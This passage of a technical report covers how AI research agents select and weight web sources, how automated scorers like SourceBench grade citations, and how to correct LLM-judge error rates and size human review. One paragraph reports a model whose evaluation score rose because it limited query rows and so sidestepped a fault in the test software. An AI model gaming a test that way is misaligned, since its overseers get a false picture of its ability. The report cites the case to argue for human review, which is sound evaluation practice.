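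However, the test favoured judging sites by their authority, because the researchers deliberately mixed well-known and obscure sites and chose subjects on which obscure sites often spread misinformation. The models' initial accuracy was also close to the 50% expected from guessing. A filter that uses only an address can't distinguish a 2021 government page from a current one.

Yao and colleagues also tested how well models judge authority. They used PageRank, which scores a site by how many important pages link to it, as the correct answer. They acknowledge that PageRank can rank a respected specialist blog below a mainstream news aggregator, and that some official sites score poorly because few other sites link to them. A model that matches PageRank closely will make the same mistakes.

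A system can instead estimate reliability from a source's record. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, present a method for this. (They are a different group from the Hwang and colleagues who compared human and AI judges.) The method works by cross-checking:

1. Give every source the same weight.
2. Put a set of factual questions to each source separately. For each question, accept the answer with the most weight behind it.
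3. Score each source by the share of its answers that match the accepted ones, ignoring questions it can't answer.
4. Turn the scores into new weights and repeat until they settle.

With *N* sources, the weight is

weight = *N* × reliability − 1

In one example, six sources were checked for the return date of a television series. Three had no answer, two gave November 2018 and one correctly gave November 2017. A simple vote picks 2018, but weighting the sources by estimated reliability picks 2017. The two sources for 2018 had reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32 and weights of 0.56 and 0.92, or 1.48 together, while the source for 2017 had a reliability of 0.89 and a weight of 4.34.

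The researchers mostly tested the method on simulated sources with a known mix of true and false documents, where it consistently beat ordinary retrieval. With ten sources, answering from the four most reliable gave 66.3% accuracy, and limiting the choice to sources with relevant information raised this to 72.7%. The researchers also estimated the reliability of two politicians and an account on X by checking their claims against Google News. The estimates were 0.18, 0.54 and 0.66, close to the true values of 0.17, 0.61 and 0.74.

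Cross-checking does badly on the encryption case because the institute copied the agency. If this were the only question, the first vote would be two to one for "safe". The agency and the institute would each get a reliability of 1 and a weight of 3 × 1 − 1 = 2. The designer would get a reliability of 0 and a weight of −1, so the wrong answer would win the next round by 4 to −1. More questions could restore her weight, but a blog about one program covers only a few. Hwang, Park and colleagues acknowledge that the method is hard to apply to specialised topics, where there is little to check against. It also needs regular updates, since sources change.

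Judging each page separately handles the case better than scoring the whole site. *SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scores a page's freshness separately from its authority, so the government page could lose marks for age but keep its high mark for authority. An agent could make the same distinction when choosing sources, and also check who wrote each page and where the facts came from. The last two checks matter because the institute's page has today's date and so would score well on freshness. Judging pages takes more reading than scoring a site, and no test in this report compares the two approaches in a research agent.

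### Ratings beside the answer

A model that judges a site by its address relies on what *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) calls presumed credibility, a general assumption about a type of source. Reputed credibility comes from a third party that has examined the source, such as NewsGuard, which sells credibility scores. NewsGuard (2026) announced in May that its browser extension would display these scores beside the sources that ChatGPT and Gemini cite. If ChatGPT cites TASS, the Russian state news agency, the reader sees a score of 15 out of 100 and advice to proceed with maximum caution.

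The label appears after the model has chosen its sources and written the answer, so it does nothing to improve either. It saves readers from investigating the publisher, which few of them do. But they still have to work out which sentences to distrust, and the announcement includes no test of whether they do. NewsGuard also offers a chatbot that draws only on 12,000 publishers its analysts consider reliable. This chatbot uses the ratings as an approved list before it answers, so it has the same drawbacks as other approved lists.

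Human ratings should be good at exposing the fake institute, but only once an analyst has reviewed it, which is a problem for new sites. Novaknown describes the Alaska Independent, which a political group publishes under a name much like that of the unconnected Juneau Independent. The Alaska Independent registered its website on 30 May 2026, and the Juneau paper reported on such sites ten weeks later, on 7 August. NewsGuard concentrates on news and information sites, so it may never rate the designer's blog. A good score for the government agency would also apply to its outdated page.

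### Training that rewards better sources

Developers can also train the agent to choose better sources, but current rewards may barely depend on them. *Dr.Credit* (2026) trains research agents with this one:

reward = 0.70 × rubric + 0.15 × citations + 0.05 × format + 0.05 × searches + 0.05 × length

The citation term measures whether the references are real and support the claims. The search term rewards more searches, up to a limit. Source quality can affect the reward only through the rubric. If a rubric had 26 equally weighted criteria and one concerned sources, that criterion would be worth about 0.027 of the reward, compared with 0.09 for citation support. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) likewise bases its citation reward on support and formatting.

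An experiment from October 2026 comes closer to rewarding good sources. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, first examined 256 answers from Tencent's search assistant Yuanbao, all of which had passed a check for correctness. In a third of them (33.2%), the citations for a main claim all went back to one origin. The researchers then trained a small model to grade answers by asking up to six questions in order:

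1. Does the main claim cite a real page on the subject?
2. Do at least two cited pages support it?
3. Do those pages have independent origins?
4. Does the answer notice any conflict between sources?
5. Does it state an agreement without exaggeration, or attribute each side of a conflict to its source?
6. If there is a conflict, does it weigh the sources' authority, dates and consistency properly?

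The grade is the number of the first question the answer fails, or 7 if it fails none. Zhao and colleagues used this grade as the only reward for training another model, Qwen3-8B, to write answers from pages that had already been retrieved. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which played no part in the reward, graded 512 answers from before and after the training:

| Grade | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1: no relevant citation | 186 | 20 |
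| 2: only one supporting source | 42 | 4 |
| 3: sources share an origin | 123 | 172 |
| 4: overlooks a conflict | 63 | 110 |
| 5 to 7 | 98 | 206 |

The average grade rose from 2.83 to 4.19, but most of the gain came from answers that began to cite at least two supporting sources. Among answers that passed the first two grading questions, the average was 4.16 before training and 4.34 after. This comparison is rough because the later group includes possibly harder topics, where the untrained model had failed to cite properly. Still, the training seems to have been much better at teaching the model to cite several pages than at teaching it to look for independent ones.

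The model also couldn't search again. If every retrieved page copies the same original source, an honest answer can't score above a 3 unless the model finds another page. The experiment therefore tests which retrieved pages a model cites and how it uses them, but not whether it would look for a better one.

On the encryption question, this reward would at least penalise an agent for counting the agency and the institute as two independent sources, and for ignoring the designer's disagreement with them. The agent would still have to choose between the agency's authority and the blog's more recent date. Always preferring one or the other would be unsafe, since on another question the newer page might be the institute's. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* also warns that rewarding individual search steps can improve one aspect of searching while making another worse. For example, an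 agent rewarded for citing official sites might learn to stop opening blogs.

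## Turning human findings into automated tests

A developer who tries one of these remedies needs to know whether the agent's sources have improved, but paying experts to read every new batch of reports is slow and expensive. It may also be unnecessary. People had to discover that Anthropic's agents favoured content farms, but once they had described the problem, a program could check every report for it by the same standard. On this view, people need to find each kind of failure only once. Anthropic comes close to this position in its January 2026 guide to testing agents, where it advises that occasional human review is enough once a grading system is robust.

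Turning a human finding into an automated test requires a program that can recognise the failure. Anthropic's judge apparently had a source-quality criterion when the testers found the content farms, so besides naming a problem, somebody has to build a scorer for it and measure how often the scorer is wrong. The evidence on how to do this comes mostly from tests of chat models and statistical work on AI judges. None of the studies in this section tried the whole procedure on a research agent.

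### SourceBench

SourceBench, from February 2026, scores the pages an AI system cites, not the text of its answer. Jin and colleagues took 100 queries, 20 from each of five existing datasets, which cover shopping, multi-step factual questions, fact-checking, debates and questions from the forum Quora. They ran the queries on 12 systems: eight chat models with search, three search tools built for AI (Exa, Tavily and Gensee) and Google's ordinary search. This produced 3,996 sources. A language model, Qwen-Plus, gave each page eight scores from 1 to 5. The table shows what earns a 5 and how much the model's scores differed from people's on average.

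| Metric | A page that scores 5 | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Answers the query fully | 0.56 |
| Factual accuracy | Backs its claims with primary sources | 0.37 |
| Objectivity | Is neutral and gives several viewpoints | 0.50 |
| Freshness | Had an update within the past year | 0.91 |
| Ownership | Discloses its address, phone number and leadership | 0.54 |
| Author | Names an author with credentials a reader can check | 0.44 |
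| Domain authority | Belongs to a government, university, major news outlet or established brand | 0.41 |
| Layout | Has no intrusive adverts | 0.46 |

The first three scores count one and a half times as much as the others, and the total is scaled to 100:

overall score = 100 × (1.5 × sum of the first three + sum of the other five) / 47.5

The rubric explicitly gives content farms a 2 for domain authority. But if a page's only fault is scoring 2 instead of 4 on that criterion, its overall score falls by only about four points. A developer who wants to catch content farms should therefore look at the score for each criterion.

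In the encryption example, the designer's blog could get 5 for its named expert author and 4 for domain authority, as a "niche expert". However, the outdated agency page would get an undeserved 5 for authority, because SourceBench automatically gives that score to government addresses. The fake institute would get an undeserved 5 for freshness, because recently updated pages automatically get that score.

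*JADE* (2026), a method for grading professional work by AI systems, sorts sources into four tiers by domain. It can also weight them by position, giving the first citation a weight of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on. In a report with 20 sources, the first would carry 28% of the total weight. That may suit a short answer built on one main source, but the first link in a long report often supports only a background fact.

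On SourceBench, GPT-5 scored highest, at 89.1, and Tavily lowest, at 78.3. CiteTrace also put GPT-5 first for source suitability, using different questions and a different rubric, which makes the result more believable. GPT-5's sources overlapped least with Google's first five pages of results, while 55% of Tavily's were on those pages. This fits the complaint of Anthropic's testers that good sources can rank low in search results. But a small overlap doesn't guarantee quality, since Gemini 3 Pro came eighth with an overlap of only 21%.

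Another experiment is relevant to whether a developer should invest in a better model or a better search tool. Jin and colleagues connected two DeepSeek models, only one of which reasons before answering, to Gensee and Tavily, the highest- and lowest-scoring of the three AI search tools. The values in the last column below come from applying the formula for the main results to the eight published scores.

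| DeepSeek model | Search tool | Published score | Score by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning | Gensee | 76.0 | 85.4 |
| Reasoning | Tavily | 75.8 | 85.6 |
| Reasoning | Gensee | 74.1 | 83.4 |
| Non-reasoning | Tavily | 70.1 | 79.0 |

Jin and colleagues conclude that a non-reasoning model with better search outperforms a reasoning model with worse search. The published gap is only 0.17 points out of 100, with no margin of error, and applying the formula reverses its sign. A narrower finding is better supported: switching from Tavily to Gensee raised the non-reasoning model's score by about six points. The same switch lowered the reasoning model's score by about two. The search tool can evidently affect scores, but the experiment doesn't establish that it can replace reasoning.

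Yiying Zhang, the corresponding author, also has a commercial connection to this result through an affiliation with GenseeAI, which the paper discloses on its first page. Zhang's other affiliation is the University of California, San Diego, the only one the other four authors list. The GenseeAI affiliation is a good reason for someone else to repeat the experiment, though it doesn't make the result wrong.

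Outsiders can do part of that work, because Jin and colleagues have released their code and a set of public queries. For the official rankings, however, the SourceBench team judges every entry itself on hidden queries, according to WukLab's *SourceBench Leaderboard for cited source quality in generative engines*. Hiding the queries keeps developers from tuning a system to the test, but it also means outsiders can't check the official scores.

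### What 45 labelled pages can show

The average errors in the first table come from 45 pages that two graduate students graded by hand. Jin and colleagues also used these pages to choose the worked examples in the scorer's instructions, so the scorer's errors would probably be larger on new pages.

The paper's own figures show errors above 0.5 points on relevance, ownership and freshness, although it describes the errors as within 0.5 points on every metric. The freshness error is 0.91 on a five-point scale. Such errors matter less when ranking systems than when judging single pages, because random mistakes tend to cancel out over the roughly 330 pages from each system. But errors don't cancel out if the scorer consistently overrates pages whose owners change the date without changing the content.

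Average error is also a poor measure of whether a scorer can find content farms. Suppose that 36 of the 45 pages deserve a 4 for domain authority, five deserve a 5, and four are content farms that deserve a 2. A scorer that gave every page a 4 would be off by 5 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 13 points, or 0.29 per page. That is lower than SourceBench's 0.41, yet the scorer would miss every content farm. A developer also needs to know what share of the content farms the scorer catches, and 45 ordinary pages may contain too few to measure this.

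### From a complaint to a scorer

A developer building a scorer for a research agent should start by describing the failure precisely. "Bad sources" is too vague. For the blood-pressure drug, a usable description would be that the agent cites a page that copied its figure from another source when it could have cited the original. Anthropic considers a test case good if two experts would independently reach the same verdict on it. Reviewers can each apply the description to a few sources on their own, then rewrite it where they disagree.

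People then label a sample of the sources the agent cited in real reports. The sample should include good sources that look bad, such as the designer's blog, as well as bad sources that look good, because a scorer tested only on bad blogs could get full marks by rejecting every blog. Similarly, when Anthropic tested Claude's web search, it needed both questions that called for a search and questions that didn't, because a test with only the first kind can produce an agent that searches for almost everything.

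A scorer for research agents should receive the query, the cited page, the claim it is cited for and the other pages that the agent's searches returned. SourceBench's scorer receives the query and the page but, like DEER's judges, none of the alternatives. *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026) studies how agents respond to users' priorities by comparing the agents' queries, the sources those queries returned and the sources the reports cited. A developer could use the same records to study source quality.

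Even those records may not be enough. If the ten articles filled the agent's search results, the trial won't be among the alternatives, so the scorer should run its own search, perhaps in a database of medical papers. It should then name the better source it found so that a reviewer can check it. Anthropic recommends letting a judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks information, which would suit a page whose origin the scorer can't trace. Anthropic also advises against grading the exact steps an agent took, since agents often find valid routes that nobody expected. This scorer would be consistent with that advice because it compares the cited source with the available ones and ignores the order of the searches.

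Next, the developer compares the scorer's ratings with people's ratings on new sources that weren't used to write its instructions. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI bodies, calls for such a comparison on a representative sample. It also warns that automation can lead testers to measure whatever a machine can easily score. For sources, that is usually the website's reputation. The guidance formally excludes tests of agents but adds that many of its practices apply to them.

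Finally, each confirmed failure becomes a regression test, which checks that an old problem has not returned. In the drug example, the test would store the question, the ten articles, the trial and the reason the trial is better. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 tasks from real failures and expects an agent to pass nearly all its regression tests. Running the test on saved copies of the pages shows whether the agent chooses well among them, and running it with a live search also shows whether the agent finds the trial. The developer needs both versions and has to check the live one periodically because pages move or change.

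One run of each test is too few, because an agent can behave differently each time. If it chooses a copied article in 20% of runs, it passes a single run 80% of the time but ten independent runs in a row only 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). Runs that share saved files or the same broken tool are not independent, so Anthropic advises starting each run in a clean environment.

### Correcting the scorer's count

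A scorer that makes mistakes can still provide a useful estimate if the developer knows how often it makes them. Its sensitivity is the share of weak sources that it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable sources that it passes. Suppose that the comparison with people gives a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95%, and that the scorer flags 15% of the sources in a large set of reports. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for both kinds of mistake with a formula from 1978:

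true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.15 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.10 / 0.55 ≈ 18%

If 182 of 1,000 sources are weak, the scorer flags 109 of them and wrongly flags 41 of the 818 acceptable ones, for a total of 150, or 15%. The corrected estimate for the whole set is right even though the scorer misses 73 weak sources and more than a quarter of its flags are wrong. A user therefore can't rely on the correction to judge whether a particular source is weak.

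Because most sources are acceptable, the estimate depends heavily on specificity. With the same 15% flagged and the same sensitivity, it changes like this:

| Specificity | Estimated share of weak sources |
|---|---|
| 98% | 22% |
| 95% | 18% |
| 90% | 10% |
| 85% | 0% |

In the last row, mistakes on acceptable sources would account for every flag.

The developer estimates these error rates from a limited number of human labels. With labels for 100 weak and 100 acceptable sources, Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a 95% range of roughly 11% to 25% for the true rate, however many sources the scorer reads. If people instead labelled 200 randomly chosen sources and ignored the scorer, the range would be about 13% to 24%, so human labels alone would be more precise than this scorer for a single measurement.

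Lee and colleagues found the same for all seven AI judges they examined on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on pairs of answers, but on another benchmark one of the cheaper judges beat human labels alone. By their condition, when 18% of sources are weak, a scorer with equal sensitivity and specificity would need about 90% on both to beat human labels alone. A weaker scorer can still be worthwhile if the developer can reuse it on many later sets of reports without paying for new labels each time.

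That saving depends on the scorer's sensitivity and specificity staying the same. Lee and colleagues' correction does allow the share of weak sources to change, which is why a developer may deliberately collect 100 of them for calibration. Suppose an updated agent still cites weak sources 18% of the time, but the new ones look more like research papers and the scorer catches only 30% of them. The scorer now flags 9.5% of sources, which the old correction turns into 8%. The developer would wrongly report that the share of weak sources had more than halved.

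Fiedler (2026) reports a similar error with real data in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, which compared two models on biology exam questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the AI judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers. Its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A correction that assumed the same error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval well away from zero. Fiedler recommends checking the judge's error rates separately for each model and making weaker claims when they differ. The same arithmetic applies when a judge grades web sources instead of exam answers.

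The correction also treats the human labels as correct, although experts often disagree about sources. It assumes that the sources are independent too, but citations in the same report are not. The unsuitable citations in CiteTrace were concentrated in some of the answers, so 1,000 sources from 40 reports provide less information than 1,000 sources from 1,000 reports. To account for this in the margin of error, the developer should treat each report as one unit, for example by repeatedly drawing random sets of whole reports and recalculating the estimate for each set.

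### How many reports to read

A scorer can't count a failure that nobody has described, so people also need to read some reports without a particular failure in mind. If a failure affects a share *f* of reports, the chance that *n* reports include at least one affected report is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

| Share of reports affected | Chance that 20 reports include one | Reports needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
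| 10% | 88% | 29 |
| 5% | 64% | 59 |
| 1% | 18% | 299 |

Twenty reports are enough to make a common failure likely to appear, but not a rare one.

When reviewers find no examples of a failure, they can use the "rule of three" to estimate how common it could still be. Drug researchers use this rule when no patient in a trial suffers a particular side effect. If a failure occurs in none of *n* cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its true rate is about 3/*n*, which approximates the solution of (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for *p*. After 60 reports without the failure, it could still affect up to about 5% of reports. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples of more than 30. With 20 reports, the rule gives 15%, while the exact limit is 13.9%.

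The rule also works for subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains, but the limits are much looser. If only ten of the 60 clean reports were on medicine, the failure could still affect up to 26% of medical reports (the exact limit).

All these figures assume that a reviewer notices the failure every time it occurs. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* makes the same point about trials, where "no side effects" may mean nobody looked properly. If reviewers notice a weak source in only 60% of the affected reports, the chance of finding a failure that affects 10% of reports in a sample of 20 drops from 88% to 71%, and the upper limit on the failure rate after 60 clean reports rises from 5% to about 8%.

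The figures also assume that the reports are independent and resemble the ones users will request. If the 20 reports cover only four subjects, and the failure depends entirely on the subject, the reviewers have only four independent chances to find it. The probability of finding a 10% failure then falls from 88% to 34%. Twenty questions on different subjects are therefore a better test than five versions of each of four questions.

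### Why people still need to read reports

Permanent human review is unnecessary for failures that people have described and a scorer can reliably detect, such as citing content farms. But a content-farm scorer would not have flagged Gemini for citing Radio France's satire as news. A reviewer had to find that problem before anyone could write a test for it.

Reviewers are most likely to find new failures in reports that the scorer passed, since the rejected ones mostly show known problems. At about half an hour per report, reviewing the 299 reports in the table would take roughly 150 hours, so user complaints are a more practical starting point for finding rare failures.

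Reading the records of an agent's work can also reveal that its score is wrong. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes how an Anthropic engineer, Buleandra, was about to report a substantial improvement in a new model. The records showed that the model had started to limit the number of rows in its database queries, which happened to avoid a fault in the test software. Much of the improvement disappeared when Buleandra repaired the fault. A score for source selection could rise for an equally irrelevant reason, for example because poor pages stopped loading and were no longer counted.

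Official guidance supports combining automated tests with human review. NAAIMES recommends automated tests as a baseline or first screen, with periodic human review. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announces draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST, acknowledges that automated benchmarks can't meet every evaluation objective. Anthropic's guide says that human review of a robust grader can be occasional, but it also advises teams to read a sample of transcripts every week. These recommendations are compatible because a team can stop grading every report by hand and still read enough of them to notice when the grader stops working.

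Changes to the agent are a better guide than calendar dates to when a scorer needs a full recheck. A new model may choose pages of a kind the scorer handles badly, which would change the scorer's error rates. A change in the search tool can have the same effect, sometimes abruptly, as when Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations collapsed within a week in August 2026. A higher limit on tool calls can also matter, since it lowered citation support in tests by Onweller and colleagues.

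If AI systems begin to favour pages with a named author and a recent date, content farms can easily add both, which would make SourceBench's author and freshness scores less useful. A developer can detect this by having people label a new sample that includes sources the scorer passed. If the scorer needs new instructions, the developer should also use the revised version to rescore saved reports from earlier agents, so that people can tell whether a change in the score came from the agent or the scorer.
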